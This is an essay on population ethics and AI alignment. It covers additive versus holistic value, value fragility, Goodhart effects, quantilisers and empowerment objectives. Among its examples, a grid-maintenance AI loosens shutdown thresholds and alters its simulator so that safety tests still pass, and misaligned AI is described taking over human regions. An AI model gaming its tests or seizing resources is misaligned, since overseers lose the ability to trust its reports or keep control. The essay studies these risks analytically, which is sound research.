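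In all these cases, one life affects the value of another through a total, an average or a measure of inequality that covers the whole universe. A large background keeps that quantity nearly fixed. Desert, promises and the value of originals depend on relations between particular people, acts and things, which a large background doesn't weaken. If either Ann or Bill once did something terrible, and only one of them can flourish now, who should flourish still depends on who did the terrible thing, even if there are a trillion aliens.

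The same is true on a bounded view. Suppose the value of the universe is f(T + h), where T is the value of everything elsewhere and h is the value of humanity's part. If T is huge, f is nearly linear and we can rank our options by h. But h doesn't have to be a sum. If replacing an oak wood with a beech wood makes history worse, that loss is part of h, so which wood is better this century still depends on which was there last century. Similarly, we could apply Tarsney and Thomas's results to lives whose value already takes desert into account. That would give us a sum over whole lives, which wouldn't let us judge each decade separately.

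Some versions of these values depend on the whole universe. If justice requires happiness to be in proportion to virtue among everyone who ever lives, a large background population could fix the ratio of happiness to virtue, and we could then compare each new person with that ratio. If extinction is especially bad because it would leave no humans anywhere, the extra loss disappears if there are humans on planets we can't reach. The extra loss remains if extinction is especially bad because it would end our own history.

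On views that value variety, such as the Saturation View, a large background makes value nearly additive only if it already contains many lives like the ones we might create. In the composers and gardeners example, if distant planets contain 10,000 composers and no gardeners, our first 100 gardeners add 80 to the value of the world, while our first 100 composers add only 0.002. Gardeners also have steeply diminishing returns, so value isn't close to additive. If the planets contain 10,000 of each, both kinds of life add very little, but the value they add is almost proportional to their number, with each gardener worth about 1.25 composers.

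### Holistic nearby, additive far away

These results suggest a mixed position, in which value is holistic within a life or a civilisation but additive across distant ones. This position keeps our judgments about desert and promises without making a decision about a child depend on the welfare of unreachable strangers.

It is difficult to draw the boundaries between groups. Tarsney and colleagues argue that there is no workable compromise between averaging everyone's welfare and adding it up, because summing the averages of separate groups has problems from both approaches and some new ones. Valuing variety only within each civilisation causes similar problems. Suppose a civilisation is a group of people in contact with one another. Two hundred composers in a single civilisation are worth 90.9. If a broken radio link splits them into two civilisations of 100, they are together worth 166.7,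 even if nobody's life changes.

The mixed position avoids this if the holistic part comes from particular relations and not from belonging to a group. In a simple version,

V = Σ vᵢ + Σ rᵢⱼ

where vᵢ is the value of life i, including its shape, and rᵢⱼ is the value added or lost because of a relation between lives i and j, such as a kept promise or an undeserved advantage. For most pairs of lives, rᵢⱼ is zero. We don't have to sort people into groups, so it doesn't matter that chains of relations can connect us to ancient Egypt. Value is additive between two civilisations if no such relation connects them, and nearly additive if only a few do.

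To find the scale at which value becomes additive, we can take a relation that seems to matter and move the people or things it connects further apart. Suppose two people commit the same crime and one gets twice the sentence. If this is unjust when they live in the same country, is it still unjust when they live on two planets that trade with each other, on two that lost contact long ago, or on two that never had any? If the injustice disappears once they share no institutions, then we can judge the fairness of sentencing separately on planets without shared institutions. Promises might matter across greater distances, because settlers can carry an obligation to another galaxy.

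Two of the earlier cases would show whether even whole civilisations are too small to value separately. In one, we choose between many identical colonies and fewer different ones. In the other, saving a human population seems more important if it is the last one anywhere. If there is no contact between civilisations and nobody is bored or deprived, someone who still prefers the different colonies, or still gives extra weight to the last population, must reject additivity between civilisations. Someone who loses both preferences under those conditions can accept it, even if they think value within each civilisation is thoroughly holistic.

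## Does separability make value more or less fragile?

If value adds up across distant civilisations, one that goes badly can't make the others worth less. Whether this makes value robust depends on the kind of mistake. Additivity limits the damage from some mistakes to the regions where they happen, but it doesn't protect against a mistake that an AI makes everywhere at once, which is the kind the value fragility thesis is about.

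### Nine digits out of ten

According to *Value is Fragile*, the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by goals that inherit human morality reliably and in detail. Yudkowsky gives other examples besides the mind that lacks boredom. One mind wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care what they are about, so it feels as if it has helped a friend without helping anyone. Another makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky thinks more than one small change to human values would, on its own, remove almost all of the future's worth, but he doesn't think every small change would.

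*Complexity of value* distinguishes the fragility thesis from the claim that no short list of rules could capture what we care about. It compares fragility to a phone number, since dialling nine of the ten digits correctly doesn't reach someone 90 per cent similar to your friend. The comparison clarifies the thesis but gives no reason to believe it. A cake missing one of its ten ingredients may be inedible or nearly as good as intended, depending on the ingredient.

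In an essay from the series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith generalises the lesson, writing that extreme optimisation for slightly wrong values tends to lead somewhere worthless or horrible. The closest thing he has found to a formal argument for this is "extremal Goodhart", a version of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A measure can track value well among ordinary options but badly among the far larger range open to a powerful AI. A top score may then be no evidence of value, in which case we should expect the top-scoring option to be about as good as one picked at random.

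Suppose that one option in a hundred is excellent, with a value of 10, and the rest have a value of 0. An AI rates every option accurately, except that one in ten thousand, chosen at random, gets a rating of 20. The AI looks at some number of options and takes the one with the highest rating.

| Options the AI looks at | Average value of the one it takes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 6.28 |
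| 1,000 | 9.06 |
| 10,000 | 3.74 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 |

The ratings are equally accurate in every row. Searching more widely helps until the AI starts to find the wrongly rated options, and after that the AI does no better than chance. But if the wrong ratings were all 9 instead of 20, searching more widely would do no harm, because an excellent option would still have the highest rating. The argument therefore works only if wrong ratings can be higher than the best accurate ones. Carlsmith agrees that it needs a much fuller account of when and why the measure stops correlating with value.

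*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) defines several possible outcomes of optimising a measure of a goal. In one, the measure stays informative as optimisation continues, and the goal reaches its maximum. In the strong outcome, the goal falls to its minimum. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that the strong outcome is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI. They add that developers need to limit optimisation because nobody can tell in advance where more of it starts to do harm. The argument for limits is more convincing than the claim about the default. Not knowing where harm starts would justify caution, but it doesn't show that the worst outcome is the usual one.

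### Leaving something out

Carlsmith mentions Katja Grace's point that the minds in Yudkowsky's examples are all slightly wrong in a rather specific way, which is that each lacks an entire ingredient of human value. A mind that had every ingredient in slightly wrong proportions might do much better. Grace also suspects that the argument assumes an AI that takes over quickly and keeps its first values forever, although people might have time to correct it.

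In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a robot whose objective includes only some of the attributes of the world that people care about, when limited resources force trade-offs between those attributes. They prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could lower that attribute further and use the resources to increase one in its objective.

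Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four scores can't add up to more than 100. Suppose diversity and well-being start at 7 and the other two at 1, for a total of 16. If the system maximises only revenue and engagement, the total may first rise to 20, when all four scores are at 5, but it ends at 14.1, with revenue and engagement at 7.1 and the other two at 0.

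This loss is modest. Under the theorem, optimizing any incomplete objective eventually makes things arbitrarily bad if two conditions hold. The first is a form of compactness, meaning roughly that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. The second is that at least one of the missing attributes can fall low enough.

To see why the second condition matters, suppose that income a and health b can add up to at most 10, and that utility is

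U = −e⁻ᵃ − e⁻ᵇ

so each attribute matters less the more of it there is. An even split gives a utility of about −0.01. A robot that maximises income alone will take everything it can from health. If health can't go below 0, utility falls to −1. If health can go down to −5, income rises to 15 and utility falls to −148.

This utility function is a sum over attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that their compactness condition holds whenever utility and the resource constraint are both such sums, further increases in an attribute add less and less utility for the resources they use, and no attribute reaches a point where increasing it takes almost no resources. So separability across attributes doesn't prevent this kind of disaster.

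They also study remedies, under extra assumptions about the shape of the utility function and the constraint. If the robot leaves the attributes missing from its objective unchanged, any gain by that objective is a real gain. People can also keep replacing the objective, which works if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for them to react. In the model, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. This supports Grace's point about correction, but it is hard for a robot to preserve attributes that nobody has told it about.

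### Slightly wrong in what way?

The philosopher Neth objected in 2026 that this model considers too few kinds of objective. An objective can take every attribute into account and still be simpler than what people value. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports this objection and identifies a condition under which objectives that depend on every attribute can still be catastrophic.

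Fragility is a kind of sensitivity, so whether value is fragile depends on which errors we have in mind and what happens after someone makes them. "Slightly wrong" has at least two meanings, and they lead to opposite answers.

It can mean that the AI is never wrong by much. Suppose its rating of a region is always within ε of the region's true value v. If it picks arrangement a when b is really the best, a must have at least as high a rating as b, so

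v(a) ≥ rating(a) − ε ≥ rating(b) − ε ≥ v(b) − 2ε

If each region scores between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.01, a history of 100 regions loses at most 2 points out of 100, however powerful the AI is, so value isn't fragile in this sense.

"Slightly wrong" can also mean that the AI is right about nearly everything but may be badly wrong about the rest. Cross and colleagues illustrate this with two trains approaching a junction where an AI controls two switches.

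| Setting | Human rating | AI's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The AI is wrong about one setting in four, and enough optimisation makes the crash certain. Cross and colleagues prove that if people rate some states higher than others but none as perfect, an AI that is wrong about just one state can have a rating that leads to the worst outcome. The more states people rate as perfect, the more errors are needed for this to happen.

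This result shows that a disastrous rating exists, not that training is likely to produce it. If the AI were wrong about one random setting and gave it a random rating between 0 and 1, it would choose the crash only one time in forty. But a crash becomes more likely with more options. Twenty switches have about a million settings. An AI that gives random ratings to 1 per cent of them will rate about a thousand of those above 0.9 and choose one of these, which on a busy railway will probably cause a crash.

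Real errors aren't random, and an AI that understands why one crash is bad will probably recognise others. But it could be close to right on familiar cases and badly wrong on strange ones that nobody thought to check. Cross and colleagues therefore favour designs that limit optimisation, such as quantilisers, which choose at random from the top-rated fraction of options. In the first table, a quantiliser choosing from the top 1 per cent of 100,000 options would get an average value of 9.9, compared with 0.10 for choosing the highest-rated option.

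### Three errors in a hundred regions

We can see what separability contributes by dividing a history into 100 equal regions, each worth 1 if things go as well as they can. On an additive view, the history's value is the sum of the regions' values. We compare this with a holistic view that differs in two ways. First, all the regions take part in a shared project, so each region that drops out lowers the value of every other region by 0.02. Second, a grave wrong halves the value of everything that happens after it.

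Here are three possible errors. An accident could leave ten regions empty. An AI could apply the same slightly wrong standard in every region, so that each is worth only 0.05. Or the people in the first region could commit an atrocity that makes their region worth −5 but doesn't affect life in the other 99.

| Error | Additive view | Holistic view |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Ten regions empty | 90 | 72 |
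| Slightly wrong standard everywhere | 5 | 5 |
| Atrocity in the first region | 94 | 44.5 |

Additivity limits the damage from the accident and the atrocity to the regions where they happen, but not the damage from the wrong standard. If value is additive, we can multiply one region's value by 100 to get the history's value, but we still don't know how much a region loses when the standard is slightly wrong. If each region were worth 0.95 instead of 0.05, the history would keep 95 of its 100 points on either view.

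Additive values also make the second error more likely to reach every region. Under additive values, the best history usually consists of copies of one arrangement, so an AI that maximises a sum will fill every region with the arrangement it ranks highest. If that arrangement is a mistake, no region is likely to turn out well by luck. An AI that valued variety would create many arrangements, and some of them might be good.

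Additivity doesn't limit an atrocity's effects, either. If the perpetrators stay in power and make life worse in every later region, the sum includes the loss in each one. And some kinds of holism make a history's value more robust. If later generations can partly redeem an old wrong by acknowledging it and making amends, the whole history may be better than the sum of its regions.

### A universe in two halves

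A thought experiment from the AI safety literature shows how much additivity can matter when an AI cannot affect us. Someone gives an AI its goals and sets it to work in one half of the universe, after which neither half can affect the other. People's values and the AI's goals are both additive across the two halves.

If the AI chooses actions for their effects, it has no reason to seek power over the people in the other half, because that half adds the same amount to the AI's total whatever the AI does. Suppose each half contains 50 of our regions. People make the most of theirs, which are worth 1 each, and the AI's are worth 0.05 each. The total is 52.5 out of a possible 100. The AI has wasted nearly half of what the universe could have been worth, but people lose nothing in their own half.

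The people's half keeps its full 50 only because value is separable. If variety is valuable, an AI that filled its half with lives like ours could make our lives worth less, even though nobody here would know. In reality, an AI would also share our half of the universe. Most goals would give it a reason to compete with people for resources, so an AI with a slightly wrong standard could take over our regions too.

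Carlsmith points out that the argument for fragility may also apply to differences between people. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with repeated bliss or experience machines, outcomes that Yudkowsky's essay treats as disasters. Even two utilitarians might have slightly different ideas of perfect happiness, and each might find the other's ideal universe nearly worthless. If we doubt that human differences matter this much, we should also ask whether every small error in an AI's values would matter that much.

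The two utilitarians could each take 50 regions. If each values a region filled with their own kind of happiness at 1 and one filled with the other's kind at 0.05, they both get 52.5. But tossing a coin for the whole universe also gives each 52.5 on average, so with additive values they have no reason to prefer the division. Someone who would be satisfied with a few dozen good regions would much rather divide the universe.

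### Five factors

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* argues that even a future without a misaligned AI could lose most of its potential value. It describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are happy, free and at peace. This future might still contain a serious moral error that its inhabitants don't notice, such as treating vast numbers of digital minds as property.

Forethought multiplies several factors together to show how a single flaw can greatly reduce a future's value. Scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is 0.02. If there are five independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average future is worth about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile is worth 0.48.

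Forethought calls a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best feasible one. If the best feasible future is worth 0.48, about 1.5 per cent of futures in this model are mostly great. Elsewhere the essay defines the best feasible future as one better than 99.99 per cent of the others. Such a future would be worth about 0.64, and 0.6 per cent of futures would be mostly great.

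These results depend heavily on the factors being independent, but a society wise enough to get one thing right may be more likely to get the others right. If all five factors always had the same score, about 13 per cent of futures would be mostly great. The results also depend on the range of scores. If no factor fell below 0.8, even the worst future would be worth 0.33. It also isn't obvious that we should multiply the scores. A world of happy people who all have the same personality seems worse than a varied one, but it doesn't seem close to worthless.

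The factors are attributes such as autonomy, not regions, so value can still add up across regions. If it does, a collapse of autonomy in ten regions reduces value only in those ten. A collapse of autonomy in every region is another version of the wrong standard.

### Demanding and undemanding views

Forethought's other argument, about regions, is that if value is linear in resources, a mostly great future has to use most of the resources within reach, and use them almost as well as possible. A civilisation that uses 70 per cent of the resources at 70 per cent of the best efficiency gets only 49 per cent of the possible value. Since we could affect about 20 billion galaxies, an ideal civilisation that stayed in the Milky Way would get only about one part in 20 billion of that value.

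The more the best use of a galaxy exceeds other good uses, the harder it is to find one that is good enough. Forethought thinks the best use is probably far better than the others, because wealth, the popularity of books and the intensity of experiences all have a few extreme cases that are far larger than the rest. In one preliminary survey, more than half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But intensity isn't the same as value, and a gap between two moments in a human life is weak evidence about what other minds could experience. If many uses of a galaxy are nearly as good as the best, then on linear views a good future requires scale but not much precision in how galaxies are used.

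Forethought's conclusion is also weaker than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky describes dull, pointless futures, whereas Forethought's common-sense utopia is wonderful by ordinary standards and falls short only compared with what a civilisation could do with billions of galaxies. The estimate also leaves out any serious effort to bring about the best outcomes, so it measures how narrow the range of such outcomes is rather than our chance of reaching one.

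Views with an upper limit on value might seem less demanding. If the limit applies to the whole universe, though, they are nearly linear in practice, so the limit has to apply to the difference humanity makes. It then matters how we count good and bad. Let x be an amount of good or bad, measured in star systems, and let f(x) = x/(x + 1). A utopia around one star is then worth 0.5. We can apply f to the good and the bad separately, or to whatever good is left after subtracting the bad:

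separate: V = f(good) − f(bad)

joint: V = f(good − bad)

Suppose humanity settles 10²² star systems and all but one are wonderful. If we count goods and bads separately, the good is worth slightly less than 1 and the single bad system subtracts 0.5, so the future just misses being mostly great. With two bad systems, the future's value falls to 0.33. If we count goods and bads jointly, a few bad systems make no noticeable difference.

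| View | What a mostly great future needs |
|---|---|
| Linear in resources | Most resources, in nearly the best use |
| Limit on the value of the universe | The same in practice, if the universe already contains enough value |
| Low limit on humanity's difference, counted separately | Almost nothing bad anywhere |
| Low limit on humanity's difference, counted jointly | Enough good left after subtracting the bad |

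Forethought finds separate counting more natural and concludes that most plausible views are demanding. But separate counting has the strange implication that a universe of wonderful star systems with one miserable exception is no better than a single wonderful star system with nothing else. Joint counting has problems too. If a million galaxies of misery exactly cancel out a vast amount of happiness, the total is zero, and adding one utopia around a single star raises it to 0.5.

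Neither of these last two views is additive, because what one region contributes depends on how much good or bad there is elsewhere. Giving up additivity can make value either more or less fragile, since one of these views requires a near-perfect record while the other allows much to go wrong.

### How much would an AI need to know?

Separability also affects how likely people are to give an AI the wrong standard in the first place. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about people's preferences an AI needs before it is safe for the AI to pursue outcomes at full strength. Under their assumptions,

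information ≥ (1/p) × D

Each outcome has some chance of being achievable by a capable agent, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and p is the highest such chance. D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. Dividing by p makes the requirement much larger because any one safe outcome that people describe may turn out to be impossible, so the AI needs a long list of alternatives.

Marklund and colleagues give the example of an AI that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective rewards few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Since most outages are protective shutdowns, the AI loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. People could correct either fault once they noticed it, but they can't list every possible fault in advance. Marklund and colleagues estimate that describing one outcome might take terabytes,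 and that a safe objective might need millions or billions of such descriptions.

An AI that acted at random would do little harm in this example, because causing a blackout takes skill. Marklund and colleagues prove that even an objective with very little information can improve on the status quo if it limits the AI's capabilities by the right amount. In the first table, too, a moderate search gives the best results.

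Their main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. They recognise this as a limitation and extend the result to clusters of similar outcomes. But additive values are structured differently. If no single region counts for much, two histories that match in 99 of 100 regions must have nearly the same value, so their values can't be independent.

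People have far less to explain to the AI if value is additive. Suppose each of the 100 regions could contain any of ten arrangements, giving 10¹⁰⁰ possible histories. If value has no structure, the AI needs a separate number for each history. If value is additive, it needs only 1,000 numbers, one for each arrangement in each region. If the same standard also applies in every region, it needs only ten.

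With only ten numbers to get right, people can try an arrangement in one region and judge how good it is before the AI copies it to the other 99. The trial is informative because, on an additive view with one standard, the arrangement will be worth the same in every region. But if people misjudge the trial, the AI will repeat their mistake in all 100 regions.

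## How could human power stand in for human values?

Several researchers have proposed that an AI should aim to preserve and increase people's ability to get what they want, whatever that turns out to be. Their reasoning is that an AI that doesn't need to know people's values can't get them slightly wrong. Parents do something similar when they save money for a baby without knowing whether she'll spend it on medical school or a boat. To build such an AI, someone has to define this ability, or power, precisely enough for a computer to measure it, without mentioning anyone's values.

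### Power as information

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed one definition in *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control* (2005). They noted that a bacterium surrounded by sugar, a high-ranking chimpanzee and a person with money all have more options than others of their kind. To measure this, they treated the world as a communication channel, like a telephone line. Someone sends a message by acting, and the message that arrives is the state the world ends up in. Their empowerment is the most information they could send this way:

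E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

Here s is the present state, A is a sequence of actions and S′ is the later state. I is the mutual information between A and S′, which is the average number of bits we learn about one by observing the other. We take the maximum over all ways of choosing the actions.

If each action has only one possible result, a person's empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states they can reach. A person in a corridor with four unlocked doors to four rooms has 2 bits. If two of the doors open into the same room, they have about 1.6 bits. A person in a broken lift that goes to a random floor whichever button they press has 0 bits.

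Researchers first used empowerment to motivate agents to increase their own control, and some still do. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, trained agents to maximise their own empowerment in the survival game Crafter, and the agents learned to build a house. An AI meant to help people has to maximise the people's empowerment instead. Christoph Salge and Polani suggested in 2017 that this aim could replace Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics.

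### Influence to use later

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) considers how people could compete with AIs that have the wrong goals. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to shape the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that would give them as much "flexible influence", which they can decide later how to use. "Stealing" here means copying. If an AI that wanted a universe full of paperclips would start by buying factories and computers, an AI working for people could buy them too, before anyone had decided what to use them for.

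In the comments, Wei Dai points out that the assumption is easily confused with a stronger one, that this influence would lead to a good future, even though people might waste it. Wei Dai also doubts that people could copy a subtle strategy they don't understand. An AI that respects its users' mistakes will do worse than one that understands their goals and pursues them directly. Christiano replies that users wouldn't have to choose the strategy. They could ask the AI to make money and keep them in control of it, and let the AI judge which resources will be useful. But he shares the worry that people will hand their resources to an AI with the wrong goals because it seems like a good idea at the time.

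Jacob Cannell's essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) proposes increasing human power as an AI's whole objective. Knowledge, wealth, health and influence help with almost any long-term goal, so an AI that increases your long-term power serves your long-term values without having to learn them. Cannell adds that a capable selfish AI would need to estimate its own future power anyway, so making it altruistic might only require it to estimate someone else's.

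The "almost" in the title covers motives such as sexual attraction and love for one's family, which Cannell doesn't think a drive for power explains. Cannell expects the values that differ most from a desire for power to be the most likely to change as people change, so building today's version of them into an AI could be disastrous. The likelihood of change is a reason not to fix these values permanently, but they still matter now. For example, someone who wants to spend this week with a dying friend gains little from having more influence in thirty years.

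### Bits that nobody wants

Empowerment can include power that people can't use. Cannell notes that a fairly short sequence of keystrokes would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. You have no way of working out that sequence, but the formula includes every sequence you could type, so it counts the money as within your reach.

It can also count power that people have no use for. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person who has one of four goals and can make three moves. An assistant can connect either a board of seven useless switches or controls that let the person reach any of the goals.

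| | Switchboard | Working controls |
|---|---|---|
| The person can | Flip one switch or none at each move | Reach one goal at any of the three moves, or none |
| Possible histories | 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 | 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 |
| Empowerment | 9 bits | 3.7 bits |
| Goals within reach | None | All four |

An assistant that maximised empowerment would connect the switchboard.

Measuring how much the outcome reveals about the person's goal doesn't help. If there are two possible goals, and the controls deliver the one the person wants 90 per cent of the time and fail otherwise, the outcome reveals 0.9 bits about which goal they had. If someone swaps the wires so that each control delivers the other goal, the outcome still reveals 0.9 bits, but the person never gets what they wanted.

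Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared measures in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with 50 situations to rank. The average rank correlation between empowerment and a score based on how reachable the goals were was only 0.58. Every outcome in these environments was somebody's possible goal, so useless switches could not have caused the disagreement.

### Counting the goals someone can reach

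*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) therefore defines power in terms of goals. A goal is a set of states of the world. For example, "Ann lives by the sea" is the set of all states in which she does. For each goal on a long list, the AI estimates how likely Ann would be to reach it if she tried. It doesn't try to guess her actual goal.

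The estimate relies on a model of how people behave, including their habits, their mistakes and what they expect of one another. In this model, people cautiously plan for the worst action the AI hasn't ruled out, so the AI can increase their power by making binding promises about what it will do.

Ann's power is then

W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

where V(g) is her chance of reaching goal g (here V is a probability, not the value of a history) and the sum covers all the goals on the list. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham favour 2. To see what it does, suppose Ann can choose either between two certain outcomes or between two coin tosses that have four different possible outcomes in all. With the tosses, she can give herself an even chance of whichever outcome she wants.

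| Ann chooses between | Sum if ζ = 1 | Sum if ζ = 2 | Power if ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two certain outcomes | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 bit |
| Two coin tosses | 4 × ½ = 2 | 4 × ¼ = 1 | 0 bits |

If ζ were 1, having a 50% chance of reaching each of four goals would give Ann as much power as being certain of reaching either of two. Raising ζ to 2 gives more weight to reliability. The logarithm makes power add up across independent choices. If Ann can choose any of four jobs and any of eight homes, she can reach 32 combinations, which gives her 5 bits of power, 2 from the jobs and 3 from the homes.

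In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) revise the theory and derive more of it from axioms. As in the 2025 version, a goal counts for less the longer it takes to reach. If the discount is 1 per cent per step, a goal Ann is sure to reach in ten steps counts as about 0.9.

Because the measure accounts for people's mistakes, it can be higher when they have fewer options. Suppose Ann picks the option she wants 88 per cent of the time from a menu of two, 60 per cent from six and 28 per cent from twenty. With ζ = 2, the sums are about 1.6, 2.1 and 1.6, so six options give her the most power. Empowerment doesn't account for mistakes, so an AI maximising it would keep adding options.

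People sometimes give the wrong order, which is another reason for an AI to ask for confirmation. Suppose Ann gives the wrong order one time in ten, and each step of delay reduces the value of getting what she wants by 1 per cent. On Heitzig and Potham's formula, her discounted chance of getting what she wants is 0.891 if the AI obeys immediately, 0.964 if it asks her to confirm once, and 0.958 if it asks twice, so the AI should ask once and then obey.

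### Adding up across people and time

To combine different people's power, let X be the sum inside the logarithm, which is roughly the number of goals someone can reach. In the simplest version of the objective, each person contributes −1/X. Here are some scores for Ann and Bob:

| Ann's X | Bob's X | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | −0.67 |
| 2 | 4 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | −1.000001 |
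| 1 | 5 | −1.2 |

The least powerful person matters most. If Ann and Bob each have two options, nothing the AI could give Bob would make up for leaving Ann with only one, and so with no real choice.

With more people, this protection disappears. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol have two options each, which gives a score of −1.5. If the AI leaves Ann with one option and gives Bob and Carol five each, the score rises to −1.4. A stricter version replaces 1/X with 1/X^ξ. Heitzig and Potham prove that the AI then won't take away Ann's last choice if at most 2^ξ − 1 other people, who also start with two options each, stand to gain. Protecting her from a billion people's combined gains would require a ξ of about 30. With ξ that high, the AI would attend almost entirely to whoever had the least power.

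The AI then adds up expected scores over time, giving later periods less weight. In the 2025 version, the score for each period is

U = −(Σ X^−ξ)^η

with η slightly above 1, so that a steady level of power is better than a mixture of good and bad periods. The 2026 version can also penalise uncertainty about how much power people will have.

Finally, the AI doesn't always take the action with the highest expected total. It chooses at random, with better actions more likely:

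probability of an action ∝ (−Q)^−β

Q is the expected total after the action and is always negative. β controls how strongly the AI favours the best action. If β is 5, the AI is 32 times as likely to choose an action with a total of −1 as one with a total of −2. Heitzig and Potham expect their measure to miss some subtle aspects of power, and they worry that fully maximising it would drive those aspects to very bad levels. Quantilisers limit optimisation for the same reason.

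But randomness is risky when there are many bad actions. If one action has a total of −1 and a thousand have −2, the AI will take one of the thousand about 97 per cent of the time. A higher β prevents this but brings the AI closer to full maximisation.

### A separable measure

Heitzig and Potham's measure is itself built on separability. Under one axiom, if a goal is equally reachable in two situations, its reachability can't affect which situation gives Ann more power. This is Bergstrom's condition with goals in place of regions, and the 2026 paper uses Debreu's theorem to derive a sum from it. Under a matching axiom for people, if Carol has the same power in two situations, her level of power can't affect which is better overall. The logarithm changes the scale but not the ranking, as it did when we turned a product of regional scores into a sum.

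The measure therefore treats power much as prioritarianism treats welfare. A gain matters more if the recipient has little power, however much power others have. Someone who thinks the gap between Ann and Bob is bad in itself would reject the second axiom.

Separability over time is only partial. If η is above 1, an increase in Ann's power this year counts for more when Bob has little power this year. We can rank people's situations within a year without looking at other years, and compare Ann and Bob within that year without looking at Carol. But the total isn't a sum with one independent term for each person in each year.

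The axioms also don't account for how similar the goals are. If the list contains ten brands of toothpaste and ten careers, being able to choose any of the brands gives Ann as much power as being able to choose any career. Someone who values a variety of options, as the Saturation View assigns value to a variety of lives, would count the tenth brand for less. A better list could avoid this, but writing one requires judging which differences matter to people.

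The list of goals also determines whether the measure counts luck as power. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) raises this problem for a different measure, on which someone who gets large rewards whatever they do would count as powerful. Suppose Ann will be rich, healthy and loved whatever she does. If these are three separate goals, Heitzig and Potham's formula gives her 1.6 bits of power, though she controls nothing. Their 2025 paper suggests a list on which each history fulfils exactly one goal, so that someone who can't affect a predictable world gets zero. The 2026 axioms require only that every state fulfils at least one goal.

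Heitzig and Potham mention a compromise in which the AI learns which goals people are likely to have and gives those more weight. This would make the toothpaste less of a problem. It would also bring back some of the risk that the AI is wrong about people's goals, which the approach was meant to avoid.

### Experiments in small worlds

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, compared increasing someone's empowerment with guessing their goal. In a simulated grid, heavy blocks surrounded a person trying to reach a particular square, and a robot could move the blocks. The robot either inferred the goal from the person's movements or increased the number of different states the person and the blocks could end up in. These are the results over 100 random goals with the person trapped in the centre:

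| The robot | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Knew the goal | 100% | 1.9 |
| Inferred it from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 2.6 |
| Inferred it from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Inferred it from every square | 50% | 2.3 |
| Increased empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

When inference failed, the robot had usually pushed a block onto the goal. The simulated person then waited beside the goal, which gave the robot no further clues. Increasing the person's empowerment was slower but never failed here. The simulation favours this method, though, because the person's problem was being trapped, which more freedom of movement is certain to solve.

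Du and colleagues then tested the idea with real people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which players steer a spacecraft onto a landing site. Calculating empowerment took too long, so the software measured how much the lander's final position varied after random actions. It added a weighted version of this measure to the ordinary reward for playing well. The software learned to steady the craft, and players landed successfully more often.

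The weight on empowerment has to be small enough for the craft to land. A lander can reach far more places from the air than from the ground, so software that gave empowerment too much weight would keep it hovering.

Cannell describes another early test, by Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues. An assistant in a grid world learned to open a door for another agent and then get out of the way, without being given the agent's goal. When the assistant planned only a few steps ahead, it blocked the entrance to a tunnel that led to the agent's reward, because the agent would have fewer options inside the tunnel.

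Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, measured "effective empowerment", the influence people have through the actions they actually take, rather than the most influence they could have. This measure helps with the cryptocurrency problem, since nobody types the winning keystrokes, and it is easier to learn from observed behaviour. Their assistants outperformed earlier methods in a harder version of the block world and worked in Overcooked, a game in which two players cook together. Myers and colleagues prove that effective empowerment is linked to how well people do on average, assuming their possible goals are spread evenly over all states.

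Heitzig and Potham tested their objective in a small grid where a locked door separated a person from part of the map. The robot treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move aside so that the person could pass. This shows that the objective can produce a helpful sequence of actions that nobody programmed. But the grid had only one person, so the experiment couldn't test the part of the objective that protects the least powerful. The 2026 paper contains no experiments and leaves larger tests to a follow-up.

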